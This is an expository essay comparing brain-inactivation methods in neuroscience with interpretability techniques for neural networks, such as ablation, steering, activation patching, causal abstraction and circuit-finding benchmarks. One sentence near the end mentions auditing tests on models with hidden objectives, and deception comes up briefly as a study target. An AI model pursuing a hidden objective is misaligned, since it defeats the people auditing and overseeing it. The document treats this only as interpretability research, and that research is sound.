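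### Two ways to silence a songbird's brain area

Neuroscientists can destroy part of a brain permanently with a lesion, silence it for minutes or hours with a drug, or switch its neurons off or on within milliseconds with optogenetics. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a trade-off that affects all three methods. Ensuring that a whole area is silenced may also silence its neighbors, while sparing the neighbors may leave enough of the area working to sustain the behavior.

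Brain interventions are also hard to interpret because their effects can depend on how soon afterward behavior is measured. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared sudden silencing with permanent damage in zebra finches. An adult male finch sings a learned courtship song, whose timing comes from a brain area called HVC. Another area, Nif, sends signals to HVC. When the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

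The drug result alone would have suggested that Nif produces the song, while the lesion result alone would have suggested that it contributes nothing. To resolve the conflict, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost most of Nif on that side, HVC activity fell at once, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. The songs returned to normal by the second day and the activity patterns by the third. Apparently HVC needs Nif's input to stay excitable, and its neurons adjust within days when that input disappears. Otchy and colleagues call such a role permissive, because the activity must be present but supplies no information that the song requires. An instructive area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks.

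They found a similar conflict in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with a drug or stimulating it optogenetically ruined the rats' performance, but rats with permanent lesions there could still do the task. One rat failed under the drug but, after a later lesion, performed as well as it had before the drug.

Optogenetic evidence is also inconclusive. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light on the endings of Nif's neurons in HVC did not change the songs of four birds as they sang, although such light did alter HVC's activity in anesthetized birds. There is no reason to expect a brief pulse at the nerve endings to have the same effect as silencing the whole area for longer.

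Recovery is also ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that an animal may recover from a lesion because the area was never directly involved, or because another area has taken over. In the finches, Otchy and colleagues could rule out relearning through practice, because the birds did not sing in the meantime. Normal behavior also doesn't prove that the circuit is back to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, but some HVC activity remained abnormal, and the researchers could not have detected this from the songs.

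### Ablation and steering

Most of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. A researcher can change one neuron, one attention head or one direction in activation space without directly changing anything else. Because the weights stay fixed, the network doesn't adapt over the following days, and she can undo the change completely. She can also run the same prompt with and without the change, so any difference in the output scores must come from the change. Each run of a small model takes a fraction of a second, so she can test thousands of components in the time a neuroscientist needs for one operation.

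Ablation is the closest equivalent of a lesion, but the researcher has to decide what to put in the component's place. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 8 and 10. Setting it to zero removes its information, but it also gives the later layers an input they never received in training, when they adjusted to values between 8 and 10. This resembles the sudden loss of Nif's input to HVC. Setting the neuron to its average of 9 also removes the information, since the value no longer depends on the prompt, but it preserves the usual level. If zero ruins the answer and 9 does not, the neuron's role is permissive. Drawing that distinction takes two extra runs of the network, while Otchy and colleagues needed lesions, drugs and days of recording.

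Steering resembles stimulation more than damage. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v to the activations a:

a′ = a + αv

If v is a direction that represents France, a positive α should make the model's text more about France, and a negative α should make it less so. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses it that way without steering.

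### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching has no close counterpart in neuroscience, because nobody can record the state of a brain area on one occasion and reinstate it exactly on another. In a well-known early use, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Ana and Ben met at the station, and Ben gave the ticket to". The correct completion is "Ana", the indirect object.

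To patch such a model, a researcher needs a second prompt that differs in the respect she wants to study. Here she could change the giver, so that the sentence ends "and Ana gave the ticket to" and the right answer becomes "Ben". She also needs a measure, such as the model's output score for "Ana" minus its score for "Ben". The experiment then has four steps.

1. Run the first prompt, called the clean one, and save the activations. Suppose the score is 3, which favors Ana.
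2. Run the second prompt, called the corrupted one. Suppose the score is −1, which favors Ben.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Suppose the score is now 2.
4. Express the change as a share of the difference between the first two runs:

normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With these illustrative numbers, the effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

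The effects of redundant components can add up to more than 1, so an effect of 0.75 does not mean that a component is responsible for three quarters of the behavior. Suppose two attention heads both carry the giver's identity, and the later layers need only one of them. Patching either head into the corrupted run might restore most of the score. In the reverse experiment, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, neither head would seem to matter, because the other would still supply the giver's identity. *Methods matter* describes the same kind of redundancy in the brain, where the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals with a permanent lesion in one of these areas soon recover, but those that lose both do not.

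In a network, the researcher can patch both heads at the same time. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so even interventions that each take little compute add up to a lot unless she has some idea of which components work together.

She also has to choose the prompts and the score before patching, and both choices affect what she finds. In the pair above, one of the two names occurs twice in each prompt. A component that only detects a repeated name would have much the same activation in both runs, so patching it would show almost no effect. Patching it might show a large effect if the corrupted prompt had a third person, Carl, give the ticket. A component that raises "Ana" and "Ben" equally, perhaps because a name is due next, makes no difference to a score that subtracts one from the other, but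 it would matter if the score were the probability of "Ana". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests showing that patching results vary with the method of corruption and the measure. Attribution graphs, which chart how features influence one another in a single run, also require the researcher to choose which output to explain.

Behavior comes first in patching in the sense that every experiment needs a behavior to score. But the behavior that Wang and colleagues chose can be described in one sentence. They found a circuit of interacting attention heads, which Vilas and colleagues mention as a good example of breaking a circuit down into parts that each perform a step. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) would want a more careful analysis of the behavior, as Krakauer and colleagues do. This seems right for deception, the main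 example in He and colleagues, because researchers have to decide what separates deception from error or fiction before they can construct a clean and a corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues could rely on the existing grammatical definition of an indirect object.

### Networks that compensate

A network's weights do not adapt to an ablation, but the rest of the network can still compensate for it, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Hu and colleagues report that after researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. They compare this with the finches, since in both cases the measured effect reflects both the part that the experimenter changed and the reaction of the rest of the system.

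However, HVC recovered over days as its neurons adjusted, whereas self-repair happens within a single run. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a closer parallel in the hippocampus. Researchers marked the 6% of cells in one region that had been active while an animal was in a place it associated with cocaine. When they silenced those cells with light, a different set of previously quiet cells immediately became active.

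Researchers can measure self-repair in a network because they can fix the values of later components. Suppose the score on a clean prompt is 3. When a researcher ablates a head and fixes all later components at their values from the clean run, the score falls to 1. When she ablates the head but lets the later components change, it falls only to 2.5. The head's direct contribution was 2, and the later components compensated for 1.5 of it. An ordinary ablation would have shown only the loss of 0.5 and made the head look unimportant.

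Well-chosen combinations of interventions can also reveal how parts depend on one another, even in brains. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon returned to normal. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Each side can evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other. This counts against a strong reading of the third premise, and a defender of intervention such as the philosopher John Bickle might welcome it. Still, the study shows where the mouse keeps the plan and what protects it, but doesn't provide an algorithm for planning a movement. The experimenters also knew from having designed the task that the mice were remembering a movement.

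### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best layers to edit to change a fact were not reliably the ones that seemed to carry it. Vilas and colleagues cite this as a counterexample to the idea that finding the components responsible for a behavior amounts to understanding it. If it did, finding them should at least indicate where to intervene to change the behavior.

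This can happen because locating a fact by patching and editing it are different tests. Patching changes an activation during one run. If it restores "Paris" as the capital of France, then information that leads to "Paris" was present at that point. An edit changes the weights for every later run, and it succeeds if the altered layer can make the model answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris". A layer might do that by overriding what earlier layers supply, even if it never carried the original fact. A developer could therefore control a model's answers about France without knowing how it recalls capitals. Finding where the information passes also might not show the developer the best place to change it. Both possibilities support the third premise, and more precise tools would not remove either.

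### Activations that never occur naturally

An exact intervention can also put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Steering does this when α is too large. If the model's activations along a direction never exceed 5 in ordinary use, we may learn little about ordinary use by pushing them to 50. Patching seems safer because every value comes from a real run, but the combination of values may still be new. For example, one component may carry the information that Ben gave the ticket while the others carry the information that Ana did.

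Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmless interventions from pernicious ones, a distinction that *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses. A harmless intervention changes activations in ways that don't affect later layers. A pernicious one produces unusual activations that affect the output through a route the model does not normally use. The researcher then sees the predicted change and attributes it to a mechanism that plays no part in normal behavior. Otchy and colleagues make a related point about brains, which operate within a limited range of activity, so a sudden local disturbance can upset distant circuits. Someone studying a network can check whether the altered activations are unusual by comparing them with millions of ordinary ones, but this will miss cases in which the altered state looks ordinary and is wrong only for that prompt.

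### Testing a whole algorithm

The interventions so far test whether a component matters, as simulated lesions of a microprocessor do. In both cases, the results do not amount to an algorithm. In the most promising reply to the third premise, the researcher first writes down a complete algorithm and then uses interventions to test whether the network carries it out. This approach is called causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability that would guard against "just-so" stories.

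Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what an explanation would still lack if scientists had perfect access to a brain. They answer that it would lack a computation, described at a higher level, whose causal structure matches the system's.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Two circles and two squares should get the answer yes. So should a circle with a triangle and a square with a star, because both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

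- B₁: are the two objects in the first pair the same?
- B₂: are the two objects in the second pair the same?
- C: do B₁ and B₂ have the same value?

If a network uses this algorithm, some part of it should hold the value of B₁. The researcher guesses which part, then patches its activity from one run into another. Suppose both pairs match in the receiving run, so the answer is yes, and the patch comes from a run in which the first pair differs. If the network follows the algorithm, the answer should change to no. If only the second pair differs in the receiving run, the original answer is no, and the same patch should change it to yes. A component that only pushed the model toward "no" would fail this second test. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tests in which the network's answer matches the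 algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which two neurons together represent B₁. One is positive when the first input is larger than the second, and the other is positive when the first input is smaller. Both are zero when the inputs are equal. Earlier work had found no such set of neurons in networks trained on the task, but it did find the algorithm after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along new directions instead of neuron by neuron.

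This comes close to meeting the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set for neuroscience. The result is a list of rules that a person can follow and program, and the interventions test each intermediate step as well as the final answer. But the algorithm came from psychologists, who had proposed it as an account of how people and animals might solve the task, rather than from the interventions. Causal abstraction thus answers the complaint that intervention cannot test an algorithm, but researchers still have to find the algorithm by other means, such as analyzing behavior.

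### When any algorithm fits

The test also depends on how freely the researcher may redescribe the activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a second circuit for the same task. This circuit computes B₁ but then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, so no part of it holds B₂. But anyone who knows B₁ and the final answer can work out B₂. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A researcher who can recode the circuit's variables in any way can therefore define a new variable equal to B₂ and claim to have found B₂ in the circuit.

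Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. If the recoding can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. Two of the assumptions are that the activations in each layer still contain enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible answer some activations produce it. A sufficiently complicated recoding can then identify the inputs involved, compute the answer the algorithm would produce, and select activations that lead to that answer. A match may therefore reflect computation done by the recoding rather than by the network.

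Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm they tested first determines whether the names follow the order "A and B, A gave to" or "A and B, B gave to", then picks the answer accordingly. Only the larger models had learned the task. With a flexible recoding, however, the algorithm matched models of every size, and it matched perfectly when the weights were random. The recoding can therefore give perfect control over a network that cannot do the task, without explaining how the network works.

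Restricting the recoding to rotations and similar linear changes helped, because agreement with the algorithm then rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. But this restriction assumes that networks represent the relevant information along straight directions, and there is evidence that some do not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

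They also found that the flexible version failed when the test sentences used different names from those used to fit the recoding. A recoding that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked for new ones. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to decide which recodings to accept. The theorem shows that a perfect recoding exists, but not that one fitted to limited data will work on new inputs.

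### Gender that seems to control the verb

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that even linear recodings can mislead. They imagine a model in which one neuron, g, records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A second quantity, n, controls the verb, giving "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Since "the man" and "the woman" are both singular, n is −1 for each.

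A simple recoding makes gender appear to control the verb. It replaces the pair (g, n) with (g + n, g), which loses no information, since subtracting the second number from the first gives n again. The sentence about the man has g = −1 and n = −1, so its pair becomes (−2, −1). The sentence about the woman has g = 1 and n = −1, so its pair becomes (0, 1). Patching the first number from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (0, −1). Converting back, g is still −1, but n is now 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model outputs "are". A researcher might conclude that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, although the gender neuron is not connected to anything.

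The researchers call this a parasite feature because it links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They found the same thing in Pythia-1B, a real language model, using recodings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also proved that, under stricter conditions, rotations alone can produce parasite features. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that agreement between a model and an algorithm under interventions does not by itself show where the model represents each of the algorithm's variables.

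Nobody would believe that English verbs agree with gender, so that example does little harm. The second example is more worrying because its false hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an existing benchmark suggested that language models might do the same. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. They fitted a recoding that seemed to locate the carried one. Patching in its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and patches of this kind worked well.

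Then they ablated the two dimensions of activation space that the recoding used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, close to the result of removing two random dimensions. It should have fallen much further if the model needed the recoding's dimensions to carry. They also varied the activations systematically along these dimensions and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a control experiment on subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could be aligned, as expected if the model used the feature.

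The ablation is strong evidence that the supposed carry feature plays no part in the model's addition, but the researchers acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden some of the damage. The ablation also doesn't show how the model does add. To find out, someone would have to propose another algorithm and test it as carefully.

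## Testing the methods on systems that are already understood

An ablation can show that an account of how Llama 3.1 adds is false, but there is no known correct account to check against. Researchers therefore test their methods on systems they already understand, either because engineers designed the system or because someone trained it to work in a particular way, to find out how often the methods mislead them.

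### Donkey Kong transistors

The best-known test of this kind is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). It used the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which is nearly identical to the chip in the Atari Video Game System. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon, and traced the connections among its 3,510 active transistors. A simulation built from this map gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

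Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviors of one animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and the joystick hardware had not yet been reconstructed. The recordings therefore covered only the start of each game.

They hoped to recover the standard explanation taught to computer science students. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit and storing the sum in a register, a small internal memory. Then it fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

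For the lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) No transistor is specialized for a game. Each helps carry out some simple function, such as adding two binary digits, and the games use these functions differently. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the lesions that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors.

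The other analyses gave results that looked much like findings about brains:

- An algorithm sorted transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of the types had real roles, such as holding a value between ticks of the clock, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor.
- Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, as a visual neuron's firing might. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording present is directly related to the pixel's brightness.
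- Most pairs among 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons.
- Average activity in each region had rhythms like those of brain areas. On the chip, they are byproducts of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
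- Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

The last result is correct, but it explains little about how the chip processes information. They also had to compare the signals with 25 known ones to identify them. None of the analyses recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

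### Why the analyses failed

Krakauer and colleagues blame the lack of any hypothesis about behavior. They do not count ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing as behavior. They say an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the shapes and positions of the figures on the screen, the scores, and the response to the joystick, and only then ask how the chip produces them.

Jonas and Kording put more of the blame on the analyses and the narrow range of activity they recorded. Their dimensionality reduction, for example, could capture only linear relationships and could not represent a hierarchy of parts. They also suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. But they partly agree with Krakauer and colleagues, writing that better theories "could most obviously have helped". For example, someone who knew that processors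 contain adders could have looked for one.

A hypothetical fault shows how the two explanations overlap. Suppose damage to an adder makes it always carry a one out of the lowest binary digit. The chip now computes 4 + 2 as 8, but it still gets 5 + 3 right because that sum produces the carry anyway. If the errors occur only when the lowest digits should produce no carry, an engineer can work out what the damaged part does. To see this pattern, she needs control over the inputs, so that she can choose the sums, and the hypothesis that the chip adds. If she checks only whether Donkey Kong draws its first frame, she learns that the part matters but not what it does.

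An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. One team would receive a full analysis of each game but use the old methods and recordings. Another would receive no description of the games but could run any program on the chip and use better methods. If only the first team recovered the architecture, Krakauer and colleagues would be right that the missing piece was an analysis of the games. If only the second team did, the problem would be the original methods and inputs. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

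For this chip, the second team seems more likely to succeed. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, not in the processor, which also runs every other Atari game. An engineer who analyzed the play might infer that some part of the machine keeps score and so can add. But a chip wired to play only Donkey Kong could produce the same game on the screen, so even perfect knowledge of the game would not show her that this chip works by fetching instructions. To learn that, she would have to compare programs and analyze how the chip responds to instructions rather than how the game plays.

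The study is also weaker evidence about complete access than it appears. Jonas and Kording could have written simple test programs for the chip, but they used only the games because neuroscientists can't reprogram an animal. They could control every transistor exactly, but used that control for only one kind of lesion with a yes-or-no outcome. The result shows that complete recordings and single lesions are not enough to understand the chip, but leaves open what a researcher could achieve with inputs she chose herself, as in activation patching.

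### Artificial networks as test animals

A trained network differs from the chip in ways that affect both explanations. What a network does depends on its weights rather than on a separate program, so its behavior is a better guide to its internal workings than a game is to the processor's. But engineers divided the chip into named modules, while training isn't guaranteed to produce parts a person would recognize. More than half of the lesions to the chip stopped at least one game, whereas language models can partly compensate for a missing attention head. Single lesions may therefore exaggerate how specialized a transistor is and understate what an attention head contributes.

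Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that networks are better than a processor for testing neuroscientists' tools. Artificial neurons add up weighted inputs, roughly as many neuroscientists assume real ones do, so it is harder to excuse a tool's failure by saying it was designed for a different kind of system. Researchers can also record every unit in a network, so they can't blame an unrecorded region. Several network studies have already cast doubt on one popular tool by finding that how strongly a neuron responds to one kind of stimulus poorly predicts how much the network's performance depends on it. This fits the misleading brightness curves from the processor. Lindsay and David Bau make the same case for testing the tools on networks in a later paper, *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

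Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows the algorithm of a trained network. Researchers who know the answer may steer a method toward it without noticing, and systems built to be understandable may contain only the kinds of algorithm that people expect. She would judge a method by whether it leads to predictions that later experiments confirm. For example, an analysis of a network that reads noisy handwritten digits might separate activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise-related activity should make the network more accurate. She proposes four grades of result: uninterpretable, interpretable, specific enough to guide an experiment, and confirmed by that experiment. She also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every failure.

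An intervention can meet this standard by having the predicted effect even though the explanation behind it is false, as the carry experiment on Llama later showed. Researchers can catch this error if they already know the right explanation, but knowing it may also lead them to steer the analysis toward it. Tests where the answer is unknown reduce that risk.

### A circuit put there on purpose

The simplest way to know a network's algorithm is to write the algorithm first and build the network from it. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every component is for. But compiled weights, like those of the hand-programmed Breakout network, tend to be much tidier than trained ones.

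A compromise called InterpBench trains a network to use a circuit that researchers have specified in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built such a network for *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, and trained it to complete sentences about who gave what to whom. The circuit-finding methods were given the prompts and the right answers, which define the task, but not which connections between components belonged to the circuit.

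Each method had to score every connection by importance. The most direct one, exact patching, patches one connection at a time, which requires a separate run for each. Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects together from the slope of the output score:

estimated effect ≈ (patched value − current value) × slope

If a patch would raise an activation by 2, and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the original and patched values, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points in that range.

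Mueller and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the real circuit above one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking should score about 0.5. The best method, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Exact patching scored only 0.28, so it usually ranked real connections below irrelevant ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it runs so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, or because it tests connections individually and misses their joint effects. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, since attribution patching also treats connections individually and scored 0.73 or more. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods probably mean little.

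### Scoring circuits without an answer key

For ordinary trained models, MIB has to score a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behavior. Mueller and colleagues keep the circuit's connections and replace everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, on a scale where 0 is the model with everything replaced and 1 is the intact model. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and average the distance from 1, so lower is better.

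The scores below, from Mueller and colleagues, are all for the task of identifying the recipient. The first column gives the ranking score for the built-in circuit, where higher is better. The other two columns give distances for ordinary trained models.

| Method | Built-in circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
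| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching did worst on the built-in circuit, best on GPT-2 small, and poorly on Qwen. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar signals without intervening, found the built-in circuit fairly well but was barely better than chance on Qwen. Only integrated gradients did well in all three columns. The comparison is imperfect because the columns use different measures, and the distance measure favors methods that, like the test itself, patch in values from contrasting prompts. Even so, a method's success at finding one known circuit did not reliably predict its performance elsewhere.

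A small distance doesn't guarantee a circuit that anyone can understand. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely until they include 1% of the connections and match the model perfectly after that. Their average distance would be about 0.01, but in a model with 30,000 connections, the smallest successful circuit would have 300.

The second part of MIB gives the methods more help by supplying the algorithm, so they only have to find where the model represents one of its variables. For addition, the variable is the carried 1, and the test patches in its value from another sum, as in the Llama experiment described earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the expected answer in at most 65% of cases, and in the smaller Gemma-2 2B no method exceeded 44%. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question, patching at the best locations produced the expected output in at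 least 97% of cases.

The carry score could mean that the methods missed the variable or that Llama does not carry at all. The failed ablation test in the same model suggests the second explanation, but the score alone does not show which is right.

This part of the benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from a model's activations without any description of the task. Their features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables, even though Mueller and colleagues used the proposed algorithm to choose among them. The most successful of the original methods used the algorithm both to learn features and to choose among them, so researchers did best on these tests when they specified what they were looking for before they searched.

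*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes other teams' attempts to improve on these results. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods and reduced the distance for Qwen on multiple-choice questions from 0.05 to 0.04. Another discarded connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. This worked about as well as the best earlier methods on most tasks, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions it had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A third method, which traces whole paths from input to output, had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task.

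Only one team entered the search for variables, and it used more flexible ways of describing activations. Its best result in Llama for the country a city belongs to was 79%, compared with 64% for the strongest earlier method. The team made no progress on the carry. Arad and colleagues call for more controls because of the known problem with overly flexible recodings.

### From GPT-2 to larger models

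If a method works on GPT-2 small but fails on Qwen, which is only a few times larger, success on models this small is weak evidence that it will work on models thousands of times larger. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and the answer to each task is a name, a number or a letter. Built networks are also limited as tests because researchers put the circuits there. Finding one shows that a method can work where a compact circuit exists, but a large trained model may not have one for the behavior in question. Failure is easier to interpret. If a method repeatedly misses known circuits in small networks, researchers need a good reason to trust it on a large one.

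The best evidence for a claim about a particular large model is therefore a test on that model. Researchers can apply Lindsay's standard directly by using the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention nobody has tried, preferably one for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. Success on systems that are already understood can help researchers choose which method to try first, but it cannot replace this test.

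The benchmarks also do not settle the dispute over the microprocessor. Circuit-finding methods identify which connections matter, as lesions do, but not what those connections compute. Methods that locate a variable start from an algorithm someone has already proposed. Neither kind of test requires discovering an unknown algorithm, which is what Jonas and Kording wanted. The tests also specify the task in advance, so they cannot show whether a researcher needs to know it.

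Trained networks would make that experiment practical. Researchers could train networks with known circuits and give the weights to two teams, telling only one team what task each network was trained on. If the uninformed team recovered the algorithms about as often as the informed team, the case for studying behavior first would be much weaker for networks of that kind. Tests on models with hidden objectives come closer to this design, but the auditors in those tests look for a goal rather than an algorithm.

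## Known training objectives and training data

Engineers must write down an objective before they can train an artificial network, but nobody has written one down for a brain. Researchers can therefore tell one team what task a network was trained on and withhold it from another. Knowing the objective also bears on the premise that parts form a mechanism only in relation to what the whole does. If the training code already specifies what the whole is for, researchers may not need to study behavior to find out.

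### What a brain optimizes

Neuroscientists usually infer what a brain system is for from the behavior of the animal or person. In a typical example from Krakauer and colleagues, experimenters inferred the cost function of Parkinson's patients, or how they weigh effort against accuracy, from the way they move. Evolutionary theory provides an objective of a sort, but He and colleagues note that it amounts to producing more offspring, so researchers must still identify the separate abilities that serve it.

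There may also be many objectives to find in the brain. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesize that the brain optimizes cost functions that differ between regions and change as it develops.

Neuroscientists may be able to infer a circuit's function from its neural activity, not only from behavior. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) propose assuming that each neuron's responses help drive the network toward rewarded states, then calculating which reward would make the observed responses optimal. This works only if the responses are close to optimal for some reward, which is hard to check without already knowing the function.

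Another approach is to train artificial networks on candidate objectives and see which network ends up most like the brain. The fly vision model described earlier gained its predictive power this way, through training on a task that neuroscientists already knew. But a good match may not identify a single objective. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with very different objectives and architectures predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well.

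Vilas and colleagues acknowledge a difference in access between brains and artificial networks. He and colleagues find another difference at Marr's top level, because the builder of an artificial network specifies its objective. This second difference could matter more to the behavior-first argument, since behavioral work is supposed to supply the top-level account.

### What a language model is trained to do

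A language model first learns to predict text. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after "The capital of France is", that position adds 0.22 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a model that minimizes this loss makes the whole text as probable as it can.

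Developers then train the model further on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. Its loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Scores of 2 for the preferred answer and 1 for the other give a loss of 0.31, while the reverse gives 1.31. The language model then learns to produce answers that raise

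r(answer) − β log[p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)]

The second term penalizes the model for drifting far from what it would have written before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty.

A third kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for example with a score of 1 if a program it writes passes its tests and 0 otherwise. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably gained some of its ability from this general kind of reward maximization.

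The objective is written down, but the formula gives less information than it seems to about what training rewards. The first loss depends on a body of text too large for anyone to read. The reward model is itself a trained network, and nobody wrote down what it rewards. If the people comparing answers tend to favor long ones, it may reward length, and the obvious way to find out is to test it on answers of different lengths. A developer who checks the objective may therefore end up running a behavioral experiment on the reward model. Task rewards are more explicit, but they specify only the test, not what the engineer hoped it would measure. Outsiders often know even less, because the developers of the leading closed models publish neither their training data nor their reward models.

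### Explaining a network by how it learned

Some researchers think that how a network is built and trained explains it better than its circuits ever will. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Practitioners understand that code and teach it to students. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

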